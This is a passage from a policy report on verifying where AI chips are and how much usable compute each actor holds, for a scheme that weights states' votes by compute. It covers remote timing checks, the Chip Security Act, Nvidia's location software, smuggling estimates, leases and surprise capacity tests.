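The timing shows where the key is, so it shows where the chip is only if the key has never left the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer beside the landmark server and answer the server from there while the chip ran on another continent. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks.

Suppose that B, from the three-actor example, sells 50,000 chips but keeps copies of their keys, so it can still claim votes for them. If the buyer also claimed votes, the register would show two owners using the same keys, and officials would know that somebody was lying. But if the buyer wanted to keep the chips secret, officials would see nothing wrong, because only B would be using the keys to claim votes.

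In 2025, academic researchers showed that they could forge attestations from some of the secure processors that data centres use. How much this matters depends on how hard the attack is to repeat. If a technician needed an hour to extract the key from each chip, extracting 150,000 keys would take 75 people about a year, and one of them might reveal the scheme. If a single flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips, B could fake 150,000 locations with little more work than faking one.

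Researchers differ on how soon the method could be ready because they assume different opponents. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers a software-only version feasible in the near future. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, but they assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state able to take chips apart in a laboratory, while IAPS has in mind officials trying to stop smugglers. A scheme in which states vote by compute would have to withstand cheating by states, which is harder to prevent than smuggling.

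The chipmaker also needs to be honest. A server accepts a signature because the chipmaker has confirmed that the key belongs to one of its chips. Nvidia could confirm keys for chips it never built, which would add voters that don't exist, and Huawei could do the same for Chinese owners. This hardly matters for export controls, since Nvidia has no reason to invent chips that it would then have to account for. In a voting scheme, the parties would need to compare the number of keys with the number of chips that factories produce.

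### Remote checks and visits compared

IAPS estimates that a software check would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly found in September 2026 that timed signals were the cheapest of the options before the US Congress.

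| | Timed reply | Visit by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $1 million for several years of a basic software system, according to IAPS | Staff and travel for every visit |
| Precision | At best 150 km for each millisecond of reply time, from one server | The exact rack |
| Readiness | Near future against smugglers, 2–4 years against a state | Under a year |
| Frequency | Many times a day, for every chip | Occasional, usually for a sample |
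| What the owner must allow | A network connection and some software | Entry to the building |
| Main weakness | Copied keys | Dummy chips, and chips that move between visits |

Inspections and timed replies work well together because they have different weaknesses. A dummy server can't sign a message, and a small computer with a copied key wouldn't fool an inspector who asked to see the chip. Timed replies could also reduce the number of visits by showing which chips had moved or stopped replying. IAPS recommends pairing the checks with a central chip register, so that officials know which chips should reply.

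Remote checks are also less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip could reveal only its general location, which might suit a government that doesn't want to disclose the address of a sensitive site. But a general location may not be enough for an inspector who has to follow up.

### How many chips are in the wrong country

Estimates of smuggling to China give the best idea of how much sales records can differ from the real locations of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, initially thought the leakage was small, guessing that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand (CNAS, 2023).

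CNAS's next estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was far higher. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. With no count to work from, CNAS used known cases to estimate how many smugglers there might be and how large their orders were, then ran a simulation of the kind Epoch AI uses for chip ownership. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

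Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two models. One started from chips that had allegedly gone missing outside China and gave a median of about 530,000. The other started from the number of sellers inside China and how much each might sell, and gave about 700,000.

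| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Plausibly a few thousand |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

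The last three estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of the structure of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. All three rely on many of the same news reports.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators have found 150,000 chips, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% but only about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch concedes that the available evidence can't settle which rate is closer to the truth. It also averages the results of the two models, which makes its final interval narrower than either model's own. That would be reasonable if the models' errors were unrelated, but a mistake in the news reports both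 models use could push both results in the same direction.

These errors are large enough to affect votes between states. In Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China has around 2 million H100-equivalents and the world has around 22 million. China's weight would be about 9% if each chip counted where it really was, and about 6% if the smuggled chips counted in the countries named in their paperwork. Across Epoch's range, smuggled chips make up between 1.3% and 7.3% of the world total.

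A chip smuggled into China could also be counted twice, once for the company outside China that still has it on its books and once for whoever now runs it. The Chinese owner might be willing to declare it, since Epoch notes that selling these chips isn't illegal inside China. The company outside China would probably keep claiming it, because removing it from the books would mean admitting to a breach of US law.

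### Two cases behind most of the known total

Epoch's list of alleged cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that. The larger is the Super Micro case described earlier, which Epoch counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the March 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment states explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

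The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting that Epoch cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Infobae reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States, and that the company says it follows export law and will cooperate. The gap doesn't prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

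Smaller cases have gone further in court. A case involving a company called Hao Global ended in a plea deal, according to which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud over server sales that prosecutors said involved $390 million of transactions. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also mentions a US indictment from November 2025. As of April 2026, Epoch described most of the allegations on its list as not yet proven in court.

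In the Megaspeed case, comparing import records with Nvidia's catalogue revealed that 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were unaccounted for, but neither source showed where they were. If every chip had been required to respond daily to a server in Malaysia, officials would have noticed within days that some had stopped, and would have had their serial numbers.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and the Senate added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Trump administration had discussed this and two related bills with lawmakers by November but had not endorsed them.

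In early December the measure cleared what was probably its hardest remaining step. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose agreement was needed, approved including it in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

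The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let companies choose how to verify the location of chips, so the act would not necessarily lead to timed replies. Companies could use periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, or other methods that the Commerce Department approves. The committee's March 2026 version kept this approach and gave the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

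Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so owners could rearrange their chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism rests on a fair reading of the quoted text. Rehman also considers a year too long.

Compliance costs are unlikely to stop the bill. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected compliance to cost companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a duty on private companies as major. Amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would have officials study which further mechanisms are feasible and what they would cost.

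Even if the act worked perfectly, it would leave most of a register of the world's chips empty. It covers chips that go abroad, but Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the performance in their dataset was inside the United States. It also doesn't cover Huawei's chips. Because the act aims to detect diversion to countries such as China, companies could comply without saying exactly where each chip is.

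### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia first described its own system in December 2025 as a tool for keeping data centres running smoothly. Customers could choose to install a program that sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a service run by Nvidia. The program can't change how a chip works. Nvidia released the product, Fleet Intelligence, for general use in May 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would no longer be optional for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The system covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count and fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported.

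Nvidia has disclosed little about how the location check works. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the check uses server readings and communication delays, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia had given neither a timetable nor the exact method. It adds that the software can check the cryptographic identity of Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not of Hopper, which includes the H100. Epoch estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hopper chips. The lack of Hopper support seems to be a limit of Nvidia's software, since researchers have already demonstrated timed replies on H100s.

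TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which suggests it doesn't consider the software enough on its own.

### Objections from Nvidia, its critics and China

Industry has argued that location checks may not work and that they could be dangerous. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible,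 Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that checking locations is infeasible, though the system could still be easy to fool.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the fullest case against the bill. It compares the plan to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way to listen in. Manufacturers hardly used it. The centre also considers location methods brittle and untested at scale. Some, such as relying on the position a device reports, are easy to spoof.

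The Clipper comparison is weak for the signature, which reveals a chip's identity but nothing about the work it is doing. It applies better to the software around the signature, because attackers can probe any program that communicates with the outside. Nvidia said it planned to publish the source code for the part of this software that customers install, so they could check what it does.

Nvidia has also campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring anything that might hinder a chip's operation. Infobae also notes that the system could only locate a diverted chip, not disable it. But Foster wants to go further, and plans to propose next year that advanced chips should need a licence and have to verify it before they connect. Owners who accept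 location checks today might reasonably worry about what governments will add later.

China has raised the same worry. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the risk that the company's H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Assurances about the text of an American bill are unlikely to satisfy Beijing, since Congress could amend the bill. In a voting scheme, China would also rely on an American company's records to prove how many votes it should have. It would have good reason to insist on landmark servers and software that both sides had examined, and the United States would want the same for Huawei's chips.

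In October 2026, Nvidia described the diversion found so far as insignificant next to the capacity China already has, according to Infobae. Whether that is right depends largely on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. The alleged total is about 14% of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch's median implies for China if both cases are included, and about 1.5% if they are not.

Supporters of the bill accept that software checks can be fooled. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the checks would still deter smuggling cheaply, especially to large data centres, where someone would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. Such a deterrent could be worth having even if it missed a fifth of the chips. But in the three-actor example, a check that missed a fifth of B's 150,000 invented chips would leave B with 30,000 votes for compute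 it didn't have. That would be enough to deny A a majority if B and C had slightly more real compute.

### A trial that could settle the question

Nvidia's announcement gives the number of chips its software covers but no error rates. A published field trial on a fleet of similar size, at sites that independent observers had already inspected, could supply some, including the share of honestly reported chips that fail to answer quickly enough. If 2% of B's 150,000 real chips failed on the day of a count, B would lose credit for 3,000 of them. A site with poor network connections might lose far more, so the trial would have to include several countries and not just well-connected cities.

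The second is the share of misplaced chips that pass the check. To measure this, observers could move some chips without telling the people who run the check. If they moved 300 and the check caught every one, the true miss rate would probably be below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for inspectors sampling serial numbers.

That figure would hold only for chips that were moved but not tampered with. Specialists with money and time comparable to a government's would also have to attack the system and report what it cost to copy the first key and then the next thousand. If each key took as much work as the first, faking 150,000 chips might cost more than the votes were worth. If the first key cost millions of dollars and the rest almost nothing, the check could detect every chip that observers moved and still fail against a state that decided to cheat.

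## Whether chips are available to the actor that claims them

An inspector who confirms that all of an actor's chips are in the right building may still not know how many the actor can use. Some may be in boxes, in racks without electricity, or on lease to another company. Suppose A, B and C from the three-actor example own 500,000, 150,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents, but only 65% of A's chips are running, against 95% of the others'. A's weight is 58.8% based on owned chips but 49.4% based on usable chips, so even a truthful count of owned chips would give A a majority it shouldn't have.

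### From an order to a usable chip

| Step | What can hold it up | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The buyer cancels, or the factory falls behind | A contract and a deposit |
| Delivered | Customs, export licences | Delivery papers and serial numbers |
| Installed | No space, cooling or cables | A count in the racks |
| Powered | No grid connection | Electricity meters on the servers' supply |
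| Working | Faulty chips, cables or software | Correct answers to a test, at the expected speed |
| Free for the actor's use | Leases and other commitments | Lease contracts and a surprise test |

Evidence for one step doesn't confirm the later ones. Sales figures, for instance, go no further than delivery.

To find out which chips are switched on, Baker and colleagues suggest putting a meter on the unit that distributes power to each server and protecting the meter with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The meters would count chip-hours, which cloud companies already use to bill their customers. But a heater could draw the same power as a chip, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes that a power meter can't by itself confirm that declared work ran.

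### Chips waiting for electricity

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was no longer a shortage of chips. According to Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025), he had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because he lacked "warm shells". Techzine's *Satya Nadella* defines these as empty data-centre buildings with power and water already connected.

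His reported remarks don't include a number, so they don't show how much of Microsoft's stock was waiting. The effect on weights could be noticeable. If a company had bought a million chips and 100,000 were in storage, a weight based on sales records would be 11% higher than one based on a count of chips in live racks.

Stored chips don't count towards a vote, but a cap on compute would have to include them, because the owner could move them to a secret site.

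### Idle data centres in China

In China, many new data centres reportedly had too few users. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, of which just over 150 were operating. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that, according to Chinese news outlets, up to 80% of the newly built computing resources were unused. Both articles draw on the same *MIT Technology Review* investigation. A separate Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), cites four sources who put utilisation at around 20–30%.

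These figures may measure different things, even though they look consistent. A chip that has never been switched on is "unused", while a utilisation rate of 20% could describe a chip that runs five hours a day. The figures are also old. China's official total for AI compute roughly tripled between June 2025 and July 2026, and the new chips may be used more heavily than the old ones were.

A working chip with nothing to do is still available, so low utilisation is not a good reason to reduce an actor's weight. If a scheme counted only busy chips, owners would run pointless work to keep their votes. The reason a chip is idle does matter, because a site without customers could pass a capacity test tomorrow, while a site without a grid connection could not.

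The reports on China describe several causes. Many of the sites were built under a national plan to put data centres in western regions with cheap energy. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* counts 633 large data centres operating under the plan by 2024, and says reports of overcapacity soon followed. According to Malay Mail, many sites, especially remote ones, missed the target of responding to users within 20 milliseconds. Slow responses make a site less suitable for serving customers but should hardly matter for training a model there. Many centres also use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, which are difficult to combine into one service. The government was planning a state-run network to sell the surplus, with public computing centres connected nationwide by 2028. Until such a network works, adding up the chips in thousands of separate centres overstates what any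 one actor could use on a single job.

Orders and announcements are even less reliable evidence of available compute than finished buildings. Malay Mail reports that more than 100 Chinese data-centre projects were cancelled in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

### Faulty chips and slow ones

Large clusters break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training job, which ran on up to 16,384 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the stoppages. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because most faults affect few chips and engineers can restart the job quickly. Faults therefore reduce usable compute much less than a lack of power does, but a single test could understate a site's usable compute if it happened during a stoppage.

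Demand for a company's chips can be high even when their effective utilisation is not. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites a study that found this at Alibaba, based on six months of data from 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 business units.

Utilisation also makes it hard to infer an actor's capacity from work it has already done. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may do anything from under 1% to around 90% of the operations it could do in theory, depending on the work and the software. If an actor can prove how many operations a job took, then

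chips used = operations / (top speed of one chip × utilisation × time)

Suppose a laboratory proves that it did 10^25 operations in 60 days on H100s. It would have needed about 4,900 chips at 40% utilisation, but only about 2,200 at 90%. A careful verifier would credit it with the lower number, less than half of what it probably used. Under a cap, Baker and colleagues would likewise assume high utilisation, so that an owner can't account for extra chips by claiming that its work was inefficient.

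Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that officially took 10^25 operations might really have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A test designed to measure capacity avoids these problems because every chip of the same type does the same work.

### Who gets the credit for a leased chip

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips and leases 60,000 of them to an AI laboratory. If both claim the leased chips, the scheme counts 160,000. If the other actors have 900,000 chips, their combined weight drops from 90% to 84.9%.

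The obvious solution is to count each chip once, but the scheme still needs a rule for which actor gets credit for it. Suppose the cloud company is American, the laboratory is French, and the cloud company pays a Malaysian firm to run all the machines.

| Who gets the credit | Cloud company (US) | Laboratory (France) | Operator (Malaysia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Operator | 0% | 0% | 10% |
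| Tenant, with unleased chips left to the owner | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Both owner and tenant, by mistake | 9.4% | 5.7% | 0% |

Counting chips by owner is the easiest to check, since a chip register already records who owns each chip. But it would leave OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, with little weight. It would also give a lender that bought a laboratory's chips and leased them back votes on AI without running any AI itself.

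The operator is convenient to deal with because it can let inspectors in and run tests, but it has a weak claim to the votes if it only follows its client's instructions.

Counting by tenant comes closest to measuring who can use the compute, but an actor could rent chips just for the day of the count. A scheme could credit the tenant only for leases that cover the whole period the weights apply, say six months, and credit the owner for all other chips. Cloud companies would then keep the votes for chips they rent out by the hour, which seems reasonable because they decide how to use those chips. The Next Web reports that Microsoft has to choose between serving its cloud customers and running its own AI products because it doesn't have enough compute for both. It adds that Meta and SpaceX now sell compute too, so the distinction between AI developers and cloud companies is becoming less clear.

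The scheme could record each long lease in the chip register once both sides had confirmed it, as with a sale. But the two sides could agree to a lease that transferred only the votes, while the owner kept using the chips. If the register were also used to set fees or caps, the scheme would need a default for disputed leases, and the simplest would be to count the chips as the owner's.

### Promised capacity and cut-offs

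Some leases cover chips that don't exist yet. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The contract would require 4.5 gigawatts of power, which, after allowing for cooling, is enough for about 4 million H100-equivalents at the density Epoch AI estimates for Stargate Abilene. A scheme that counted contracts would have given OpenAI weight for all of these chips years before it could use them.

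A tenant can also lose chips it already uses. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. In the example above, the French laboratory depends on the American company's goodwill. The American government could order that company to end the lease, and the Malaysian government could close the site.

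Removing weight for every possible cut-off would be impractical, because almost every actor depends on somebody else's chips, electricity or software. Adjusting weights as soon as a cut-off happens would also be risky. The American government could then take six percentage points from France just before a vote and, if the chips reverted to their owner, add them to its own weight. Fixing the weights between regular counts would prevent this, but France could then vote for a few months with weight from compute it had lost.

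### Testing a private site

A private data centre could expose its models and its customers' data by publishing what its chips are doing. It could instead pause this work and run something harmless.

1. The owner and the verifier agree on a test program in advance, so the owner's engineers can read every line of it.
2. At a time nobody can predict, every site in the scheme receives a random number and saves its work. All sites have to take the test together because, as Douceur showed, an actor could otherwise use the same chips twice.
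3. Each chip uses the random number and its own entry in the register to fill its memory with data that no other chip has.
4. The chips run calculations on these data, and the verifier asks for answers at random moments.
5. The verifier repeats a small sample of the calculations. If they are correct, it credits the site with the number of chips needed to do all the work in the time available.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a memory check that would suit the third and fourth steps. The verifier has the GPU store a large set of data that software can't compress. At a random later time, the verifier sends new random numbers, which the GPU must combine with pieces of the stored data. Each piece determines which one comes next, so the GPU can't prepare the answer in advance. A correct answer that arrives on time indicates that the data never left the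 GPU's memory.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If B claimed 300,000 H100s but had only 150,000, it would have to store 24 million gigabytes with chips that hold 12 million, but it might put the rest in its servers' ordinary memory. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes on the chips and 2,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so the rest would easily fit. The verifier would therefore have to fill the ordinary memory as well, or set a deadline that only the chips' own memory could meet. The verifier would also need the calculations, because memory is cheaper than AI chips and B could buy more.

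A 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, discusses how precise the timing would have to be. Reading a server's own memory takes about 70–200 billionths of a second, and fetching data from another server takes one or two millionths. The draft's author knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell the two apart. This may not matter for a count of the whole site, because if the verifier fills all of the site's memory at once, no server has room to hold another's data.

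### Keeping outside help out

The verifier also has to make sure the answers don't come from somewhere else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that monitors every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, which don't reveal its contents, and the owner would confirm that the hashes were correct. The design has to prevent the owner from hiding much information in the traffic and the verifier from extracting the owner's secrets.

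*A system overview* gives general requirements for such equipment. The equipment should fit existing AI hardware, use parts that manufacturers already make, and take weeks or months to install instead of years. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The computers containing B's 150,000 H100s would cost around $5.7 billion at Epoch's prices, so the equipment should cost less than $570 million and ideally less than $57 million. Rival states should not have to trust the same chip, so each would check the results on its own processors. Simple optical parts that both states could inspect would connect the processors, with guards and cameras to prevent tampering.

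The draft's system does more than a vote requires. It is meant to identify every piece of AI work so that states can enforce rules on how they use AI, whereas a capacity test only requires monitoring the links while the test runs.

In one way, though, a capacity test is harder to protect, because its answers can be very short. According to the draft, hidden signals, such as radio or signals sent along power lines, can realistically be limited to less than a kilobit per second. That is far too slow to steal a large model, but in an hour, one kilobit per second could carry about 56,000 answers of 64 bits each. A site with outside help could then fake about 56,000 chips if each chip had to give only one answer, but only about 560 if each had to give 100.

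These methods need more work. Scher and Thiergart estimate, with low confidence, that it would take two to six years to prepare methods that prove what ordinary AI work a chip has done. A purpose-built test should be easier, since every site would run the same known program.

### The cost of interrupting work

The draft estimates that filling all the working memory in a pod, a unit of up to a few hundred chips, would take tens of minutes. Filling the disks would take hours, but a test that only counts chips could skip that step. If a test took an hour each month, A would lose about $18 million a year in computing time at $3 per chip-hour, or 0.14% of what its 500,000 chips could earn. Saving and restarting the interrupted work would cost extra.

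The disruption to customers could be more serious than the bill. If every data centre in the scheme stopped at once, AI services around the world would stop too. Testing a random tenth of the chips would be much less disruptive, but it wouldn't work on its own. B would have to produce answers for only 30,000 of its 300,000 claimed chips, which its 150,000 real ones could easily do. The verifier couldn't tell that a real chip was answering for an invented one unless the secret keys inside the chips were secure.

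In general, if the verifier tests a fraction s of the chips that an actor claims, the actor can pass as long as

claimed chips × s ≤ real chips

If 10% of the chips were exempt so that essential services could continue, an actor could exaggerate its capacity by 11% and still pass. Monitored network links could help by showing that the exempt chips were really serving customers.

A simultaneous test could also strain the electricity supply. Scher and Thiergart note that when Meta trained Llama 3.1, chips starting and stopping together instantly changed the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts, so the test program would have to start gradually.

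Tests can be infrequent if the penalty for cheating is large enough. The draft borrows a rule from cryptography, that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is greater than the expected gain. If a surprise test comes every 30 days on average, B can expect to keep its 12 extra percentage points for about 30 days. Since its honest weight is 17.6%, losing all its votes for 21 days would roughly cancel the gain, and losing them for two months would outweigh it. This only holds if B cares about its votes in general. It may be willing to lose them for two months if the exaggeration wins one decision that matters more than all the others.

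### The risk of leaks

An owner may still hesitate to run a program approved by a rival on the machines that normally hold its most valuable models. It could disconnect the disks where it has saved its work, run the program itself, and overwrite the memory afterwards. The answers could contain hidden information, so *A system overview* proposes that the owner recalculate everything the verifier's equipment sends out and block anything that doesn't match. The owner could also resend the messages after random delays, in case their timing carried a signal. Those delays would ruin a memory check timed in millionths of a second, so the verifier's clock would have to be inside the building.

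Even then, the verifier's equipment could leak one bit of information through a deliberate failure. The draft recommends agreeing on a limit to the number of failures, after which both sides would investigate.

Power meters could also reveal what chips are doing. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* cites an experiment in which power readings from Nvidia H200s showed, with 97% accuracy, whether the chips were training a model, running one or doing other work. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the readings on site, where inspectors could examine them under the owner's supervision. For a vote weighted by compute, inspectors would need only the total number of chip-hours.

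One reader of the draft objected that the verifier can't repeat calculations exactly unless the owner freezes all its software. The author replied that software for running models usually gives repeatable results, and the reader accepted this but maintained that they would be much harder to get in training. These objections are less serious for a capacity test than for the system the draft describes, because the test needs repeatable results from only one program, which could use whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences. But not every AI chip does such arithmetic at a speed that reflects its usual performance, so the designers would have to choose the calculations carefully.

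The same reader objected that frequent false alarms would teach the verifier to ignore real violations. When the aim is only to count chips, a chip that fails gets no credit, so the verifier doesn't need to know whether it was broken or never existed. But honest owners also have faulty chips, so the scheme could suspend an actor's votes only when the gap between claimed and verified chips is too large for ordinary faults to explain.

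### Comparing a declaration with a test

A trial with a large operator could show how much these gaps matter. The operator would need at least 100,000 chips at several sites, some of them on lease. It would declare how many chips had reached each stage, from being ordered to being free for use, and its tenants would separately declare the chips they rented. Auditors would count serial numbers and then run several surprise tests over six months.

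If nearly all the chips declared as usable passed the test, and other operators had similar results, a scheme could rely mostly on declarations and test only occasionally. If 95% passed at one operator and 65% at another, declarations would give the wrong weights even if everyone was honest. The tenants' declarations would also show how many chips had each been claimed by two companies.

The organisers should also pay a team to cheat, as in a trial of location checks. The team would claim chips that the operator doesn't have and try to pass the test with borrowed machines, extra memory or hidden signals. If it could make 100,000 chips pass as 105,000, the test couldn't settle a vote as close as 51% to 49%.

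## How to count chips that cannot be verified

Some chips will remain unverified however good inspections and capacity tests become. The scheme still needs a rule for how much those chips count, because leaving them out means counting them as zero.

### Four crediting rules

Suppose officials verify all of A's and C's chips in the three-actor example, but only half of the 300,000 H100-equivalents that B declared. They think the other 150,000 are 60% likely to be available. B invented them, but the officials don't know that. The officials could give B full credit for the doubtful chips, no credit, credit in proportion to the probability, or credit only for the number they are at least 95% sure exist.

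| Rule | Doubtful chips counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 150,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Credit by probability | 90,000 | 53.2% | 25.5% | 21.3% |
| Cautious lower estimate | 45,000 | 55.9% | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| No credit | 0 | 58.8% | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The cautious estimate depends on how closely the doubts about different chips are linked. The figure of 45,000 assumes ten batches of 15,000 chips, each real or false independently of the others. Officials can then be about 99% sure that at least three batches exist, but slightly less than 95% sure that at least four do. With a hundred independent batches of 1,500 chips, they could be 95% sure that at least 78,000 chips exist. If all 150,000 chips were said to be in one locked building, there would be a 40% chance that none existed, and the cautious estimate would be zero.

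Credit by probability seems the fairest rule and gets B's weight about right on average, but it can still get decisions wrong. A needs more than half of the votes and has them under every rule except full credit. If the doubtful chips are all in one building, there is a 60% chance that B has them and A should not have a majority, but credit by probability always gives A one. With ten independent batches, the rule is wrong much less often, because the chance that all ten exist is only 0.6%.

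Someone also has to estimate the 60%. The scheme could pay assessors according to their accuracy on batches that inspectors later check. One way is to deduct (q − x)² from an assessor's pay, where q is the probability the assessor gave and x is 1 if the chips exist and 0 if they don't. An assessor who believes the probability is 60% expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 60%, and 0.33 by reporting 90%. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes payments of this kind, called proper scoring rules, to get honest forecasts of whether an AI system will cause harm. These payments work less well when an assessor cares more about who wins the vote than about the pay.

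Giving unverified chips no credit avoids these judgements and gives owners the strongest reason to cooperate. But it also gives power to whoever controls the inspections. If A had a say in the inspectors' schedule, it could cut B's weight by delaying a visit.

### The same chips under a cap

Suppose the members limit each actor to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Officials have verified 150,000 of B's chips and think it 60% likely that B has another 150,000.

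Under a cap, giving no credit for unverified chips rewards hiding them. Officials would count 150,000 chips, well under the limit, and B could keep the rest as long as nobody confirmed them. Credit by probability gives 240,000, so B would still pass, even though it may well have 50,000 chips too many. Counting all the suspected chips gives 300,000 and puts B over the limit. A cautious estimate, which for a cap means the largest number B could plausibly have, also puts B over. With ten independent batches, officials could be 95% sure that B had no more than 270,000.

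A scheme that sets both votes and caps could use two figures for each actor, a low one for its votes and a high one for its cap. If officials used Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, China would get votes for 290,000 H100-equivalents and have 1.6 million counted against its cap. The gap between the two figures would give owners a reason to let inspectors in. But an actor that didn't have the suspected chips couldn't prove their absence, and a rival could invent suspicions. So officials would need evidence before adding suspected chips to any actor's total.

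### Why a flat discount fails

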